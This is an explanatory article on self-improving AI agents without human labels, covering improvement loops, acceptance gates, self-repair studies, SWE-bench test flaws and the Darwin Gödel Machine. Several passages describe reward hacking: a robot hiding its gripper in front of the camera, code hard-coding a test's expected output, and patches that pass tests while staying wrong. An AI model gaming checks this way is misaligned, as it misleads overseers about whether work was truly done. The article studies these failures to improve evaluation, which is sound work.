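# Self-improvement of AI agents without human labels: what works, what fails, and the risks in physical systems

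## What it means for an agent to improve itself without human labels

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by acting, looking at the result and acting again. It might edit files, run commands or move a robot arm. Some agents now also find faults in their own code or behaviour, write a change, test it, and keep it if the test goes well. *Self-improvement* means changes that a system makes to itself, keeps, and benefits from on later independent tasks. An agent that retries a failed command and succeeds has corrected itself, but it has not improved if it carries nothing over to the next task.

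To improve an AI system, developers have usually had people mark its outputs right or wrong, or pick the better of two, and then used those judgements to train the system or choose between its versions. A *label* is one such judgement of a particular output. Labels take time and money to collect, and an agent that tries thousands of changes to itself would need a great many. Self-improving agents therefore use an automatic signal instead, such as a test suite or a sensor reading. A bad signal in software usually produces bad software, but in a robot it can lead to a broken gripper or an injured person.

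### The loop

Most of these systems run some version of the same loop: attempt, judge, diagnose, change, test, keep or discard. Suppose a coding agent has the job of fixing bugs in other people's software. It consists of a *base model*, which is the trained language model, and an *agent program*, which is the code, prompts and tools around the base model (papers also say *scaffold* or *harness*). One cycle might go like this:

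1. The agent attempts fifty bugs. Each execution from start to finish is a *rollout*.
2. An *evaluator*, meaning whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, judges each rollout. Here the evaluator is each project's test suite, and 20 of the 50 fixes pass.
3. The agent reads the logs of the failures and finds a cause. Its editing tool changes the first matching line in a file, even when the right line is further down.
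4. It writes a *repair*, a change that aims to remove an observed failure. The tool now rejects an ambiguous match and asks for more context.
5. The new version runs on the same fifty bugs, and 24 fixes pass.
6. An *acceptance gate*, the rule that admits or rejects a proposed change on the evaluator's results, compares 24 with 20 and admits the repair.

Nobody looked at any individual fix, and the base model is the same as before.

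*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. A sensor check records the miss, and the system has to work out which of several possible causes is responsible. The *policy*, which maps the robot's observations to actions, may never produce the right recovery movement. The robot's *world model*, a learned predictor of what follows an action, may treat a light touch as a stable hold. Or the robot may have recovered from this failure before without storing what worked. Each cause needs a different repair. If the system keeps choosing the wrong kind of repair, the learning procedure itself has to change.

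Testing the repair is also harder. A software test takes computing time, and the developer can usually restore the old version afterwards. A robot test takes time, wears the hardware, and often needs a person to put the object back. As Luo and colleagues point out, conditions also drift while the robot practises (grippers wear, calibration shifts), and rolling back the software does not mend a damaged object. The judging step is weaker too, because an automatic grasp check can miss whatever its sensors do not measure. The robot may then learn from the wrong verdict and repeat the faulty action on real hardware.

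### What can change

In the coding example, the repair changed the agent program. Changes there are the easiest to inspect, since an engineer can read the edited code and undo the edit.

A system can also change its model's weights, the numbers set during training. It generates new training data, often from its own answers, and trains on it. When a model is trained on its own answer as if it were correct, that answer is called a *pseudo-label*. If the answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake, and there is no edited line of code to inspect.

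Robots add a third place to make changes: the policy or a *skill library*, a store of code or written guidance that an agent keeps from past tasks and reuses. These categories overlap. A policy can be written code, a neural network or both, so changing it may mean changing weights, and a skill library can grow while a neural policy stays fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can lose a good behaviour even if its policy has not changed, because a new selector no longer picks that behaviour or a revised skill no longer calls it correctly. Undoing a bad change may then require restoring compatible versions of the model, memory, tools and controller together.

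Whichever part of the agent changes, the change has to persist. The definition in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to modify its parameters, context, tools or structure based on its own experience, with a lasting effect on how it acts. The survey also describes full autonomy as an aspiration, not the current norm.

### From proof to testing

The strictest acceptance gate anyone has proposed is a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a computer whose starting software contains an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher. The software also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that states the goal formally. A typical utility function is the expected sum of all rewards over the rest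 of the machine's life.

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites of the software, each paired with a proof, until it finds a proof that carrying out the paired rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine then executes that rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

This condition requires a rewrite to be provably better than continuing to search, because the utility of leaving the software unchanged already includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber proves on this basis that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial search strategy. The machine may even replace its utility function, provided the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

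The Gödel machine cannot make an improvement that it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. For an agent built on a language model, almost no improvement can be proved. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program, and gives the example of adding a testing tool. Even such a promising change may not help, because its effect depends on the task and on how the base model was trained, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Instead of requiring a proof, the system runs each new version on benchmark tasks and judges it by its score.

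*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) falls between the two, keeping the idea of a certificate but making it statistical. Its framework separates the search for changes from their confirmation, and it admits a change only if the evidence keeps risk within a limit set for the whole run. A stricter limit lets through fewer bad changes but means missing more improvements or doing more testing.

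### How a test can admit a bad change

An agent can pass a test without doing the task correctly. A *plausible patch* is a code change that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. If a project tests its calendar function on only three dates, code that returns the right answer for those dates and wrong answers for all others will pass. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. If a robot's success is judged by whether a camera image shows an object between its fingers, the robot could score well by holding its gripper between the camera and the object without grasping it.

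Luck is enough to admit useless changes, with no fault in the tests at all. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens in a loop where none of the proposals helps. Each version gets a score with some independent random error, and the gate accepts any score above the current best. The $i$-th score to arrive is the highest so far with probability $1/i$, so among $N$ worthless proposals the expected number of accepted changes is

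$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1} \frac{1}{i}.$$

For 99 proposals, this is about 4.2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the score is expected to rise by about 2.5 times their standard deviation, even though the true improvement is zero. Real loops won't match these numbers, since versions tested on the same tasks tend to share errors. But the bias is still upward, so the rise from 20 to 24 passes on the same fifty bugs for the coding agent above could be partly or wholly due to chance.

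The remedy is a *held-out test*, one that plays no part in writing or selecting the changes. If all the proposed changes were worthless, a fair held-out test would show an average gain of zero. The test also needs a grader with different weaknesses from the one that selected the changes. If a language model that scores long answers too highly selects the changes, and a second model with the same bias grades the held-out tasks, the result will still look too good. Robots can have the same problem when they rely on cameras. Han and colleagues note that an image of a grasp can show the geometry without revealing slip, so a world model and a success detector that both rely on images may accept the same bad grasp. A force or touch sensor could detect the slip.

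### Where human judgement enters

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe that every improvement loop depends on the assumption that some signal can substitute for human judgement. They rank these signals by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work. They also sort systems into three groups by what people still do. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal judges the changes, while people audit outcomes and control deployment. In the third, the closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies changes without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey belong to the second group.

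An agent that improves itself without human labels usually still depends on human judgement. People write the test suites and choose the tasks. They decide what counts as a successful grasp, how hard a robot arm may push and when the experiment must stop. Even the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself without human approval, starts from a utility function and axioms that a person supplied. Zhang and colleagues test their agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs from which people had already removed the unsolvable ones.

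Robots need more kinds of human help. Han and colleagues list demonstrations, outcome labels, corrections during a movement, putting objects back and watching for danger, and they warn that removing one does not mean the others have been removed. Q-Planning, for example, learns to choose among actions proposed by a fixed policy. The robot gathers its own experience, but people supplied the success labels in the physical experiments. RoboCoach, which uses a world model to decide what a robot should practise next, raised average success on three robot-arm tasks from 13.3% to 75.0%. A control that spread its data collection evenly reached 30.0%, so choosing what to practise seems to have mattered a good deal, but RoboCoach also used 150 additional human demonstrations over three rounds.

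Knowing where human judgement entered a self-improving system helps to locate its likely errors. If people wrote the tests in advance, the system can miss any failure they did not think to test for. If people labelled outcomes during training, the system may depend on labels that nobody will supply after deployment.

### Four levels of evidence

A second distinction concerns what improved. *Recursive self-improvement* is self-improvement in which the system also revises the procedure that produces its later changes. Han and colleagues express the difference in two equations:

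$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the learner at round $t$, which consists of the policies, predictive models and skills that do the task. The improver, $\varphi_t$, consists of the procedures that select experience, construct feedback, produce updates and accept changes. $D_t$ is the experience available in that round. In the first equation, the improver turns the current learner and the new experience into the next learner through an update operation $U$. In the second, a revision operation $R$ produces the next improver. If $\varphi_{t+1} = \varphi_t$, the system is learning under a fixed procedure, however good the results. The recursive step happens when a revised $\varphi_{t+1}$ enters the first equation and governs the next update.

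The same component can belong to the learner or the improver, depending on its use. A world model is part of the learner when it plans the arm's next movement and part of the improver when it generates practice data. In coding agents, the learner and the improver can be the same program, since a program that gets better at editing code may also get better at editing itself. Grasping has no such overlap, because learning to pick up cups more reliably doesn't make a policy better at rewriting a training script.

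Han and colleagues then define four levels and the minimum evidence needed to claim each one. The last column shows how the levels apply to the grasping arm.

| Level | Claim | Evidence required | Grasping arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Adaptation within one task | Feedback changes the current attempt, and the change disappears at the next reset | The arm misses, shifts its grip and succeeds, then misses again after a restart |
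| L1 | Lasting gain in capability | Experience leaves a retained change that helps later independent attempts | The arm still grasps better after the restart |
| L2 | Inherited revision of the process | The system's own revision of an improvement component persists and governs later updates | The system finds that its data lack examples of slipping, changes its sampling rule and trains later policies with it |
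| L3 | Verified gain in the improver | From the same starting learner, with matched resources and independent tests, the revised improver produces larger gains | Two copies of one policy train under the old and new rules, and the new rule gives the better result |

These levels grade the evidence for a particular claim, not the system's autonomy, so a robot with plenty of human help could reach a higher level than a simulated one with none. Reaching L2 also does not guarantee a benefit, because a system can inherit a revision that makes its later learning worse.

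L3 is where the mathematics has to be careful. Han and colleagues define the gain from an improver $\varphi$ as

$$G(\varphi; x_0, B, \mathcal{T}) = J_{\mathcal{T}}\big(U_{\varphi}^{B}(x_0)\big) - J_{\mathcal{T}}(x_0),$$

which is the score $J$ on held-out tasks $\mathcal{T}$ after an improvement run with budget $B$, minus the score of the starting learner $x_0$. The quantity of interest is the average difference in $G$ between the revised improver and the old one. A positive difference is not quite enough. If the old procedure makes the learner five points worse and the new one makes it two points worse, the difference is positive and nothing has improved, so the absolute gains have to appear in the results as well.

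The proposed comparison has two forms. In the first, both improvers receive identical data, which isolates how well each uses it. In the second, each collects its own data within the same limits, so the comparison also measures how well each chooses what to practise. For a robot, those limits have to cover human time and resets as well as computing.

The shared starting point is essential because the learner and the improver normally change together. In a small example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, any improver gains 0.1 from starting state A and 0.8 from starting state B, although both states initially score zero. If an early improver is observed at A and a later one at B, their gains differ by 0.7 even though the improvers are equally good. Watching a single run for longer cannot show whether the later improver is better, so both have to be started from the same state.

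Few researchers do this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng coded 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement and found that 60% report results on tasks not used for selection, while 22% check two or more complete reruns. A language model assisted with most of the coding, and the shares were lower, 45% and 14%, in a random sample that a person coded independently. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improvement procedure, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 run an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting points with the same budget. Luo and colleagues found no study on physical robots that isolates a gain due to recursion, though several of the systems they reviewed already have the parts needed for such an experiment.

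## Language models repairing their own code from test results

In the simplest improvement loop, which researchers call *self-repair*, a language model writes a program, runs tests on it and rewrites it when a test fails. Self-repair alone only corrects the current program, because the model carries nothing over to the next task. But coding agents that edit their own programs follow the same steps, as does ASPIRE, which repairs robot programs using records of failed attempts.

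### One repair cycle

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) divides self-repair into writing code, running it, explaining any failure and rewriting the code. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, with two tests: the median of [3, 1, 2] should be 2, and the median of [9, 4, 7, 1, 5] should be 5.

1. The model writes a program that returns whatever is in the middle position of the list.
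2. The tests run. For [3, 1, 2], the program returns 1.
3. The model receives its program back with an error message: expected 2, got 1.
4. It writes a short explanation. The middle position holds the median only if the list is in order.
5. It rewrites the program so that it sorts the list first:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

Both tests now pass and the cycle stops, but the program is still wrong. For [1, 2, 3, 10] it returns 3, the higher of the two middle values. It should return their average, 2.5, because the list has an even number of elements. Both tests use lists of odd length, so nothing triggers a second repair.

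In 2023, Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4's ability to repair its own code was limited by its explanations of what had gone wrong. They had human programmers write two explanations for each of 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. Of the repairs based on its own explanations, 33.3% passed, compared with 52.6% of those based on human explanations. On the hardest problems, the rates were 3.67% and 14.67%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, versus 7 of the 80 human ones.

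Newer models also seem to benefit from working out the cause of an error before fixing it. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested repair on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Two rounds of repair raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B by 6.7 percentage points when the prompt only showed the error and asked for a fix, and by 12.2 points when the prompt asked for the root cause first. Some of that difference may be noise, because the model's score before any repair varied by 3 points between the two runs.

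### Repair without tests

Without tests, the model has to judge its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this with reasoning questions instead of code in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On the multiple-choice questions in CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

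Earlier papers had reported gains from a similar procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. When they did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5's to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Using the key prevents a model from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Without it, GPT-3.5 made that mistake on GSM8K more often than it corrected a wrong answer. On a multiple-choice question, the key would help even a model that was guessing, since each rejected answer leaves fewer options.

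In code repair, the test suite takes the place of an answer key. The loop stops when a program passes the tests, so a correct program that passes isn't changed further. But unlike an answer key, the test suite covers only the inputs that someone thought to test.

The models in this experiment are three years old, and later ones may judge their own reasoning better. Arimbur's results do not show whether they do, because the models in that study used a test failure for every repair.

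### Repair compared with a fresh attempt

A repair costs at least one more call to the model. The same money could pay for *resampling*, which means giving the model the original problem again and letting it start from scratch. If a fresh sample passes with probability 0.3, two independent samples give

$$1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51,$$

while one sample plus a repair that works 20% of the time gives

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44.$$

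Both figures are above 0.3, so an experiment that compares repair only with a single attempt will make repair look effective. Repair is worthwhile only if it fixes failed programs more often than a fresh sample would solve the same problems.

The average pass rate alone doesn't show whether it is better to repair a failed program or sample a new one. Suppose a fresh sample passes 60% of the time on half the problems and never passes on the other half. The average pass rate is 30%, but drawing two samples solves only 42% of the problems, because a second sample cannot help on the impossible half. A repair step that fixes 20% of all failures solves 44%. Researchers therefore have to run both methods on the same problems.

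Olausson and colleagues compared repair with resampling, in which the model writes new programs from scratch, and counted both first drafts and repairs as programs. On APPS, a collection of programming-challenge problems, GPT-4 with ten first drafts and one repair of each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of resampling with the same number of programs. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of resampling. Writing more varied first drafts improves the chance that at least one is nearly right, whereas ten repairs of a poor draft do little to improve it.

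Two studies from 2026 repeat the comparison with newer models. Arimbur allowed up to five attempts per problem on HumanEval. Verma, in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, allowed up to eight retries on MBPP+, a set of 378 basic Python tasks. The scores are comparable within each study but not between them.

| Study | Model | Repair from test output | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arimbur | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
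| Arimbur | Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Arimbur | Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Arimbur | Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.0% | 82.0% |

The smallest models do better with resampling, and the stronger ones break even or do slightly better with repair. Repair used fewer tokens for all four models Arimbur tested, and less than half as many for Llama 3.3 70B. However, Arimbur's resampling runs used random sampling while the repair runs always took the most likely output, so the two sets of runs differ in more than the use of repair. Repair's lead for Llama 3.3 70B is four problems out of 164.

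Verma's experiment separates the parts of a repair prompt. After a failure, the model received one of four prompts:

- the original problem and nothing else, which is resampling;
- the problem, the failed program and a bare notice that it was incorrect;
- the problem, the failed program and the real test output;
- the problem, the failed program, the real test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure before rewriting.

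At every model size, the real test output made no measurable difference compared with the bare notice. Including the failed program in the prompt hurt the two smaller models, which scored 6.1 and 6.9 points lower with the bare notice than with resampling. When the prompt contained the failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Verma calls this *anchoring*. The harm from anchoring shrank as the quality of a model's first attempts rose, and the pattern held for a second family of models, DeepSeek-Coder.

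Repair at the 1.5B size appears to gain 12.2 points compared with no retry. According to Verma, most published evaluations of self-repair make that comparison.

None of these results cover the strongest models of 2026. Arimbur tested repair on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not test resampling on either. Verma cites recent work in which frontier models lost little accuracy and used far fewer tokens when they were not allowed to run code. If that result holds up, tests may help strong models mainly by showing which program to keep, with the error messages mattering less.

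### Which errors the cycle fixes

Arimbur also recorded how often repair succeeded for each kind of error across the study's seven models. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, where a program refers to something it never defined, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but gives the wrong output. Name errors are probably easier to repair because the error identifies the missing name, while a failed assertion may reveal little about which step went wrong. On MBPP, a second benchmark with shorter problems, the models repaired about 63% of failed assertions. Failed assertions were the most common error for every model.

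Repair raised every model's HumanEval score by between 4.9 and 17.1 points. But the same tests supplied the error messages and determined the score, so the gains only show that more programs passed those tests. The faulty median function would count as a successful repair under the two tests above.

The table lists ways a median function can go wrong. In the last four rows, the tests may produce no error message, and without one the repair cycle cannot start.

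| Error | Example | What happens in the test run | Repair rate on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | A missing bracket | The program does not start | About 66% |
| Name error | The code calls `sort(xs)`, which does not exist | The program crashes and the message gives the name | About 77% |
| Other crash | The code uses 1.5 as a list position | The program crashes and the message gives the line | No separate figure |
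| Failed assertion | The code does not sort the list | A test reports the wrong output | About 45% |
| Misread requirement | The user wanted blank entries left out, but the code counts them as zero | All tests pass if their writer made the same mistake | No error to repair |
| Untested case | The code is wrong for lists of even length | All tests pass | No error to repair |
| Regression | The code sorts the caller's own list, and another function needed the original order | The median tests pass, and only a test of the other function would fail | No error to repair unless that test runs |
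| Security flaw | The code evaluates text input as Python, so a user can run commands | All tests with ordinary numbers pass | No error to repair |

A stronger model may make fewer of these mistakes in its first draft, but extra rounds of repair won't remove the rest unless a person or a model adds a test that the code fails. The model repairing the code can write its own tests, but if it misread the requirement, its tests may well repeat the mistake.

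### SWE-bench

HumanEval problems are a few lines long and stand alone. Researchers mostly use SWE-bench, released in 2023, to measure repair in real software. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request, that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch that resolves the issue.

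Two groups of tests determine the patch's score. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests already pass and should keep passing, so they check for regressions. The agent has no access to either group.

In 2024 OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Most of the evidence about plausible patches comes from this smaller set.

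Because the official tests are hidden, an agent on SWE-bench often writes its own. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how good such tests are, using 619 tasks and 82,579 candidate patches. A useful test must accept correct patches as well as reject incorrect ones, since a test that always fails would also reject every incorrect patch. The benchmark counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, so mistakes in those tests can cause it to mislabel patches.

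### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full test suite on three coding agents' patches that had already passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their original fix, so a patch can pass while breaking another part of the program. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed the full suite.

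Next they looked for patches that passed every existing test but behaved differently from the developers' fix. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It found a difference for 29.6% of plausible patches. An issue can have more than one good solution, so a difference is not necessarily an error. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all plausible patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by a little over 6 percentage points.

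One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic simplification turned off, creating an ordinary point in SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. The developers corrected the check to test whether the imaginary part is nonzero. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever simplification was off. This removed the error reported in the issue, but it also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates, a case that no test in the benchmark covered.

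Other researchers have found similar problems. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 agent, in which 12.75% were incorrect but passed the tests. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to generate extra tests and identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient.

The largest estimate comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. They added tests for code that the existing tests did not reach, then wrote plausible but deliberately wrong patches and added tests to catch those. This strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, because a stricter test can also reject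 a valid fix that its writer did not foresee. Still, the choice of tests affected which agent ranked first, so it can also affect which version a self-improving agent keeps.

Weak tests do more harm when an agent makes repeated attempts. Suppose an agent works on 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. On an easy problem, each attempt has a 0.6 probability of being correct and a 0.05 probability of being wrong but still passing the tests. On a hard problem, both probabilities are 0.05. After one attempt at each problem, an average of 75 patches pass, and 10 of them (13%) are wrong. If the agent keeps trying each problem until a patch passes, it has 200 passing patches. About 142 are correct, up from 65, but about 58 (29%) are wrong. The wrong share rises because most of the extra passes come from hard problems, where a passing patch is as likely to be wrong as right.

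When a model repairs its code, the error message it sees may contain the expected answer. The model could then write a special case that returns 2 whenever the list is [3, 1, 2], instead of fixing the bug. Resampling doesn't carry this risk because the model never sees the error message.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

A patch can pass the tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026; a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

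The reviewers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. METR also gave them some of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers approved only 68% of these, so review is evidently noisy too. The figure of one half is already corrected for this. After the same correction, the share of agents' attempts that maintainers would merge was 24.2 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

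Maintainers rejected patches for three main kinds of reason: some did not fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are functional errors, so METR's result does not show that half of all passing patches have bugs. The study had no separate category for security flaws and gives no rate for them.

The agents could submit only once, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after review comments. METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better. But a loop that accepts patches on test results alone has no reviewer to send back bad patches that pass the tests.

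### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task, from the code checker Pylint, is to add support for type hints in diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests begin. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour outside the task description. For example, the developers of SymPy fixed three issues in one change,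 and the benchmark's tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every task outside the audit is sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work in only one. This does not contradict OpenAI's finding, because METR's sample is too small and a failed patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair.

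A model can sometimes pass an unfair test from memory. The projects in SWE-bench are public, so their code and release notes can end up in training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not in the issue description. The model's reasoning included the fact that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. In the same audit, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some original fixes. A model may therefore score higher on such tasks because it remembers more, without being better at repairing code.

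OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it audited later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks. A separate review by engineers counted 249.

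The second audit found that some tests were too strict and others let incomplete fixes through. Weak coverage was the most common problem the engineers found, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents and their supervisor found it in only 4.1%. The audit covered only tasks that the filter had flagged as suspicious, so it could have missed weak tests in the rest.

When a test wrongly rejects a correct program, the agent may discard the program or keep editing it until it matches an arbitrary detail in the test. A model that trains on test results can also learn from the wrong verdict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 coding tasks, for such tests. When a test looks unfair, a coding agent has to write an alternative patch that follows the task description but differs from the original fix in the disputed detail. The audit counts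 the test as faulty only if it rejects that patch when run. The usual remedy is to add the missing requirement to the task description and leave the tests unchanged. A language model still judges whether the alternative patch is a reasonable reading of the task.

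## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that rewrites its own program

Zhang and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It starts with one simple coding agent and produces new versions of it, each with a change to its tools, prompts or workflow. The DGM replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with trials on coding tasks. "Darwin" refers to the population of versions that it keeps and makes new ones from.

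The base model stays fixed throughout, so any gain has to come from the code around it. The main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), released in October 2024.

### One round of the algorithm

The starting agent has two tools. One runs shell commands. The other displays or overwrites files, but only a whole file at a time. Zhang and colleagues kept this agent simple on purpose, so that improvements would be easy to see. On SWE-bench Verified, the DGM then ran 80 rounds like this one:

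1. **Choose a parent.** The *archive* holds every working version so far. Any of them can become the parent, but a high score and a small number of children improve its chances.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own program. The result is the child.
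4. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. **Update the archive.** The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The acceptance gate is therefore very loose, since a child does not have to beat its parent. The benchmark score matters mainly when the DGM chooses the next parent. An agent that solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ working children gets the weight

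$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50% of its tasks and already has nine children, which gives it a weight of 0.050. Another solves only 20% but has no children, and its weight is 0.047. The last solves 40% and has one child, for a weight of 0.134. The DGM would pick the 40% agent more than half the time, and the other two about equally often.

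Weak agents stay in the archive because a change can lead to improvements several generations later. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

### Changes the DGM made to itself

Several of the useful changes concerned file editing. One version added the option to view a range of lines. A descendant replaced the overwrite command with `str_replace`, which swaps one piece of text for another and fails if the old text is missing or appears more than once. Another branch pursued the same aim by adding line-based and token-based modes to the old command. It scored 23.3%, compared with 40.5% for the version with `str_replace`, so the implementation mattered as well as the idea.

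Other changes affected how the agent submits its work. One version starts again if its patch is empty or alters only test files. A later one writes up to three patches for each task, runs the project's existing tests on all of them and keeps the patch with the best result, with a model breaking ties. The final version also shows the model its earlier patches and their test results before it writes another.

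Some of this code has faults that the benchmark did not expose. The check for test-only patches treats a file as a test if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. This works for Django and Sphinx, which supply all of the first 60 tasks and keep their tests in a top-level folder. But Astropy keeps tests inside each package, so the agent would accept a patch that changes only an Astropy test.

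The best agent from the other experiment, on a benchmark called Polyglot, has a faulty insertion command. An early version of the command placed new text before a given line. A later edit made it place the text after that line, but it still rejects line numbers below 1, so it can no longer insert text at the top of a file. The agent can edit the top of a file in other ways, which may be why the fault did not lower its score.

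### Gains and transfer

Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The developer of Aider, a popular open-source coding agent, uses the set to measure Aider's performance. Most exercises require writing a solution from scratch in a single file, whereas a SWE-bench task may require changing several files of an existing project. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM separately on each benchmark. The Polyglot agents used o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, to solve the exercises, and Claude to edit their own code.

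The table compares the starting agent with the best agent from each run. It includes tests in which the researchers changed the base model after the run.

| Benchmark | Base model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
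| Polyglot, 50 tasks | o3-mini, as in the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
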